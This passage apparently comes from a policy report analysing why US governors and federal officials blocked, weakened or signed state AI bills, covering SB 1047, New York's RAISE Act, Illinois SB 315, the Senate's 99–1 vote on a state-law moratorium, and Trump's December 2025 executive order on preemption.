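The audits also require less of developers than they may seem to. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. A company could follow a poor plan perfectly and still release a dangerous model. Auditors under SB 1047 would instead have checked compliance with the law itself, which included a duty to take reasonable care.

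Illinois legislators approved mandatory audits in May and Pritzker signed them into law in early July, before the public learned about the attack on Hugging Face. A governor could therefore accept such audits without that scare, at least when the main developers were willing. The developers' support may also have done more than public alarm to change Newsom's position, although his later proposals included an emergency shutdown power, which Illinois did not adopt.

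Illinois also had less to lose than California, because few of the companies the law covers are based there and its budget does not rise and fall with their share prices. If the structural-dependence argument is right, Pritzker should have found it easier than Newsom to sign a frontier law, and he did sign one. But the two cases differed in many other ways, above all in the companies' support, so comparing them can't show how much California's dependence mattered. New York also depends less on AI developers than California does, yet Hochul weakened her state's bill.

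### Three bills that were not about frontier safety

Governors have also blocked bills on other uses of AI. These cases help to show whether governors usually veto bills that pass by large majorities over industry opposition, though they can't show how a governor would treat a frontier safety law.

On 20 November 2026, New York Governor Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required generative AI services to display a notice that their output might be inaccurate. Legislators had passed it almost unanimously. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several lawmakers, including both of them. Trade groups representing companies including OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill, warning that it might be unconstitutional (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required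 AI accuracy warnings*).

Hochul gave a similar reason. She wrote that the warning requirement covered every generative system in every context, including artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and so might violate free-speech protections. The legal argument is serious because courts limit the government's power to make companies publish statements. Lobbyists made it before she did, but that doesn't make it wrong. The bill would have required little change from OpenAI, since ChatGPT already displayed such a warning.

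Hochul's veto shows that a near-unanimous vote gives a New York bill little protection. It also shows that she did not always prefer to negotiate, since she could have sought chapter amendments exempting artistic work. Vanel said he hoped to reach a compromise with her office the following year.

Hochul was sometimes willing to cross technology companies. Earlier in 2026 she had imposed a temporary moratorium on large data centers without waiting for the legislature, and she made it a major part of her reelection campaign. Polls showed that voters were deeply skeptical of data centers, but few probably had strong feelings about a line of text below a chatbot's answer. The contrast fits the suggestion from the SB 1047 polls that governors are free to do as they like when voters care little about an issue.

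Virginia's HB 2094 would have required companies to guard against discrimination when using AI for important decisions such as hiring and lending. It passed narrowly in 2025, by 21 votes to 19 in the Senate. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March, arguing that it would burden businesses and discourage investment. Democrats controlled the legislature but were far short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

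Standard models predict vetoes like this one. The two parties disagreed about regulating business, each controlled one branch, and the bill had little support to spare. Ordinary party conflict can therefore explain Youngkin's decision without any theory about lobbyists. It can't explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047, because he is a Democrat and most Democrats in both chambers had voted for the bill.

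Connecticut's SB 2, by the Democratic senator James Maroney, dealt with similar problems. The state Senate passed it in 2024 by 24 votes to 12. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, thought it premature and let legislators know he might veto it, and House leaders never called a vote. The Senate passed a new version by 32 to 4 in 2025, but the House didn't vote on that one either.

Lamont got the result of a veto without issuing one. As with California's AB 1018, the official record suggests that legislators alone stopped the bill. Some House members may have been glad to avoid a vote, but the governor's veto threat also gave their leaders little reason to spend time on the bill.

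| Bill | About frontier safety? | Majority | Governor's action | Lobbying | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act (2025) | Yes | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | Signed after requiring a rewrite | Trade groups and investors sought a veto; Tech:NYC wanted California's rules | Release ban, spending test, about 90% of the maximum penalties |
| Illinois, SB 315 (2026) | Yes | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | Signed | OpenAI and Anthropic in favor; TechNet against the audits | Nothing after passage |
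| New York, accuracy warnings (2026) | No | Nearly unanimous | Vetoed | Trade groups for OpenAI, Meta and others against | The whole bill |
| Virginia, HB 2094 (2025) | No | Close; Senate 21–19 | Vetoed | Technology trade groups against | The whole bill |
| Connecticut, SB 2 (2024 and 2025) | No | Senate 24–12, then 32–4; no House vote | Threatened a veto | Business and technology groups against | The whole bill, twice |

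The companies' position on a bill was a better guide to its outcome than the size of its majority. Bills with overwhelming support became law intact in Illinois, became law in a weaker form in New York, and failed in New York and Connecticut. The only bill enacted unchanged was the one the leading developers supported, and governors rewrote or stopped all four that major industry groups wanted to defeat.

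This pattern supports the veto-player reading, but there are only five cases. Companies also fight bills that would cost them a lot, and a governor worried about costs to the economy would object to many of the same bills without any lobbying. The accuracy-warning bill is a partial exception, because Hochul vetoed it even though complying would have cost little.

Democratic governors in California, New York and Connecticut each resisted an AI bill that their own party had supported in the legislature, which weakens explanations that depend on Newsom in particular. Being governor may make people more cautious about regulating a valuable industry, since governors get more of the blame than legislators when the economy suffers. If so, replacing Newsom with another California Democrat in 2024 would have improved SB 1047's chances less than his critics assumed.

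### Bills that never reached a governor

All of these comparisons use bills that had already passed at least one chamber. Legislators had mostly chosen to support them, so the governor often appears to be the obstacle. Judging whether legislatures were willing to restrain frontier AI would also require knowing how many frontier bills died without a vote.

The number of frontier AI bills introduced in 2025 and 2026 is hard to establish. Trackers usually count them together with hundreds of bills on other subjects, such as deepfakes, chatbots and hiring, and can count identical bills introduced in two chambers twice. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California, New York and Illinois, the three states that had enacted frontier oversight laws by October 2026. If legislators in other states introduced even a few dozen such bills, the great majority failed.

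A high failure rate for frontier AI bills would give some support to the view that legislatures were unwilling to restrain frontier AI, but how much depends on how often bills fail in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of frontier AI bills died in committee. If 85 percent of all bills did too, frontier AI bills would have fared only slightly worse than the rest. If only 50 percent of all bills did, legislatures would seem to have been avoiding the subject. A fair comparison would also need bills of similar ambition, since legislatures pass many minor bills that nobody opposes.

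Many states had reasons not to act that had little to do with AI. A law in California or New York already requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, which people in Ohio can read too. Crowell & Moring described the three state laws as essentially a national framework. A legislator elsewhere might reasonably decide that a fourth law would add little, or that a state with no frontier developers should leave the matter to others.

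A bill's failure can be hard to interpret, as two other New York AI bills show. TCAI's *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature* describes a Gounardes bill on labeling AI-generated content that passed the Senate in June 2025 and came close to a vote in the Assembly before time ran out. Another bill, on the development and use of certain AI systems, passed the Senate in 2025 with 51 votes in favor. According to FastDemocracy, it went to the Assembly again in June 2026. Neither was a frontier safety bill, but both had wide support in the Senate and stalled in the Assembly.

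A legislature that fails to pass an AI bill one year may pass one the next. A New York bill to make developers disclose their training data was a target of industry lobbying in 2025 and passed both chambers in 2026, according to City & State (2026). In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech introduced a frontier safety bill in 2025 that failed. Legislators passed SB 315 a year later, with no House votes against it, so a count made at the end of 2025 would have listed Illinois among the states that had declined to act.

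Committee chairs and legislative leaders can also block bills, which further complicates a count of failed bills. If a chair refuses to schedule a bill that most members would support, the bill's failure is no more evidence of what the majority wanted than Newsom's veto was. Lobbyists can focus on that chair, just as they can on a governor, and the chair may be guessing what the governor will accept. The count would therefore need to record who stopped each bill and whether the members ever had a chance to vote on it.

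## A 99–1 Senate vote and a presidential order against state AI laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to let states keep regulating AI. Five months later, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to act against state AI laws. The legislature and the executive were on opposite sides, as in California in 2024, but the senators had not voted to restrain AI, and Trump had no bill to veto.

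### A ten-year ban in the budget bill

House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a package of tax cuts and spending that contained much of his domestic program. According to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*, the ban would have stopped more than 1,000 AI bills then moving through state legislatures. The House passed the moratorium as part of the whole package, so the vote is almost no evidence of how much support the moratorium itself had.

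Senators can't filibuster a budget bill of this kind, so the ban needed only a simple majority. But the bill had to concern federal money, so the Senate Commerce Committee, led by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, rewrote the ban as a condition on funding. The committee's 5 June version tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

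Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz reached a tentative deal to cut the ban to five years. Cruz said the deal protected children and creative artists and that Trump had called it "terrific", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. Blackburn then backed out, citing problems with the wording. Nextgov/FCW's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) reports that she joined the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium.

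The Senate adopted the amendment at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it. It voted during a 27-hour session of amendments and then passed the bill by 51 to 50, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Trump signed the bill without the moratorium on 4 July.

### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reports that Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after championing it. By then he had lost, so he gave up nothing by voting with the majority.

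Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats, who were united against the ban, held 47, so four Republican votes were enough to remove it. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) credited the result to a handful of Republican dissenters, but 52 Republicans voted for removal. Many of them may have joined only once the outcome was clear, like the seven California Assembly members who added their ayes after SB 1047 had already passed. Still, no other Republican voted with Tillis to keep the ban, though any who wanted to be seen defending it could have.

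Cruz said that the five-year version could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He had an obvious reason to say so, but if he was even roughly right, a majority of the Senate was ready to block many state AI laws for five years shortly before 99 senators voted against blocking any. The exceptions he described were for children and artists, and he did not mention laws on catastrophic risk.

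Most objections to the ban were also about other subjects. Blackburn feared that technology companies would exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She also said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own preemptive laws on children's online safety and privacy, so she objected less to preemption (federal law displacing state law) than to the lack of a federal replacement. Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, and hoped for a national framework.

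A majority of Republican governors signed a letter against the ban, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who organized the letter, treated the vote as a victory for states' rights. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also lobbied senators. None of these objections concerned a model that could help build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

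The vote still mattered for frontier AI. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later, and a national moratorium would have put that law in doubt from the start.

### What Trump ordered in December 2025

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told agencies to act against state laws until Congress created one.

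The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws. The review had to include laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs", as Trump accused Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination of doing. It also had to include laws that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act could fall into this second category because they are mainly disclosure laws.

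The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It could argue that a law interfered with interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal regulations, or was otherwise unlawful.

Trump also used federal money to pressure states. Those on the commerce secretary's list would lose access, as far as the law allowed, to certain leftover funds from BEAD, the federal broadband program. Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states with such laws unless those states promised not to enforce them while receiving the money.

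The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws about AI outputs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state standards. If the FCC adopted a weak standard and the courts upheld it, that standard could displace the main duties in SB 53. But the FCC's authority over AI models is doubtful, because Congress created the agency to regulate communications.

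Finally, Trump's advisers had to draft a law for Congress. Their draft could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most rules on data centers, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed legislation. The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) described child safety as exempt from the preemption efforts, but nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law.

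### What the order has done to state laws

An executive order gives instructions to federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. A federal statute can override a state law, and so can a federal regulation if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. ZwillGen therefore advised companies that state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress intervened. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, has argued against each of the administration's moves on similar grounds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

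The agencies were slow to carry out the order. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that they had not completed or announced three steps due on 11 March, including the commerce secretary's review and the FTC's guidance. The FCC's time limit had not started, because it ran from the publication of that review. In June, about $20 billion in delayed broadband money was still on hold pending new guidance, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

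States had reason to take the threat to their funding seriously. Dayen (2026), in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, reported that California had until 1 November to accept a $1.42 billion broadband grant, on terms that would stop it enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, reported that California accepted the money but disputed the terms. That dispute was about net neutrality and telephone service, but the administration could try to use grant conditions against state AI laws too.

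The task force began work in January 2026. In April the Justice Department asked to join a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law, the only state law Trump had singled out in the order. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups. This was apparently the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026).

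Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it. In May, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relied on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. The presidential order may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's legislators had been trying to amend and delay the law before xAI sued.

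The federal government had less success in Minnesota, which banned AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI sued in July and the Justice Department filed in its support. On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed to sue, and the judge found no irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and xAI appealed.

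The FTC finally voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to propose its policy statement. The statement would treat a law like Colorado's original one as preempted where that law conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. By late November, neither the FTC's theory nor the task force had led to a ruling that settled the question.

Trump's order did not stop New York and Illinois from later enacting frontier AI laws. Colorado's retreat suggests that a threatened lawsuit can influence a state before a judge rules on it, but Colorado's own politicians also had doubts about their law.

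### Congress narrows its proposals

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress the legislative framework that the order had called for. The most important bills came from two House members, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Successive proposals would have blocked fewer and fewer state laws:

| Proposal | Date | State laws it would block |
|---|---|---|
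| Budget-bill moratorium | May and June 2025 | Most AI regulation, for ten years |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise | June 2025 | AI regulation for five years, with protection for children and artists |
| Draft Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | 2026 | New duties on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting |
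| Trahan's proposed "floor" | November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one |

In return for a three-year preemption of state laws, the draft Great American AI Act would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). But House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

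The FRONTIER Act would block fewer kinds of law, but the three it covers are central to the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. California probably could not add the independent testing that Newsom's November report recommended under it. The state could do so under Trahan's floor, although somebody would have to decide whether a state law was more protective than the federal one. California might be able to create an emergency shutdown power under either version, because that is not one of the three areas.

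Trump's own position was hard to determine. In September he played down the need to check AI development but accepted that some regulation was necessary, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On 8 November he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," and was open to working on them with Democrats, provided the United States did not fall far behind China. It was unclear what safeguards he would accept, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had some "bad elements" to manage carefully, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

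These remarks are compatible if by "guardrails" he meant light rules. They may also reflect his audiences and the election. CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026) reports that his party had just lost more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats. He would therefore soon need Democratic votes to pass any AI law.

His administration accepted some restraints on AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department created a separate task force in November to prosecute AI misuse. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* describes a watchdog group's lawsuit for records of what the group called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. If the allegation is true, federal officials were informally restraining frontier developers while opposing state laws that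 restrained them.

### How far the comparison with California goes

The Senate was deciding who could regulate AI. A senator who wanted no AI rules could vote to remove the moratorium because he believed in states' rights, and one who wanted strict national rules could vote to keep it. California's legislators voted on whether to impose specific duties on frontier developers. Their 48 to 16 vote is therefore better evidence of willingness to restrain frontier AI than the Senate's 99 to 1.

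The two executives also had different powers. In veto-player terms, one official acting alone can often preserve the status quo but can rarely overturn it. Newsom's veto took effect at once because it kept the law as it was. Trump wanted to change the law in the states, which required cooperation from courts or Congress, and a year later he had achieved little.

The veto-player reading of SB 1047 would have a real parallel in Washington only if Congress passed a frontier AI law and the president vetoed it. By December 2026, Congress had sent him no such law. That could soon change, since Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the new Congress might produce a federal standard. If it passed a bill that imposed binding duties on frontier developers and left stricter state laws in place, Trump would have to decide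 whether to veto it, and an override would take two-thirds of each chamber.
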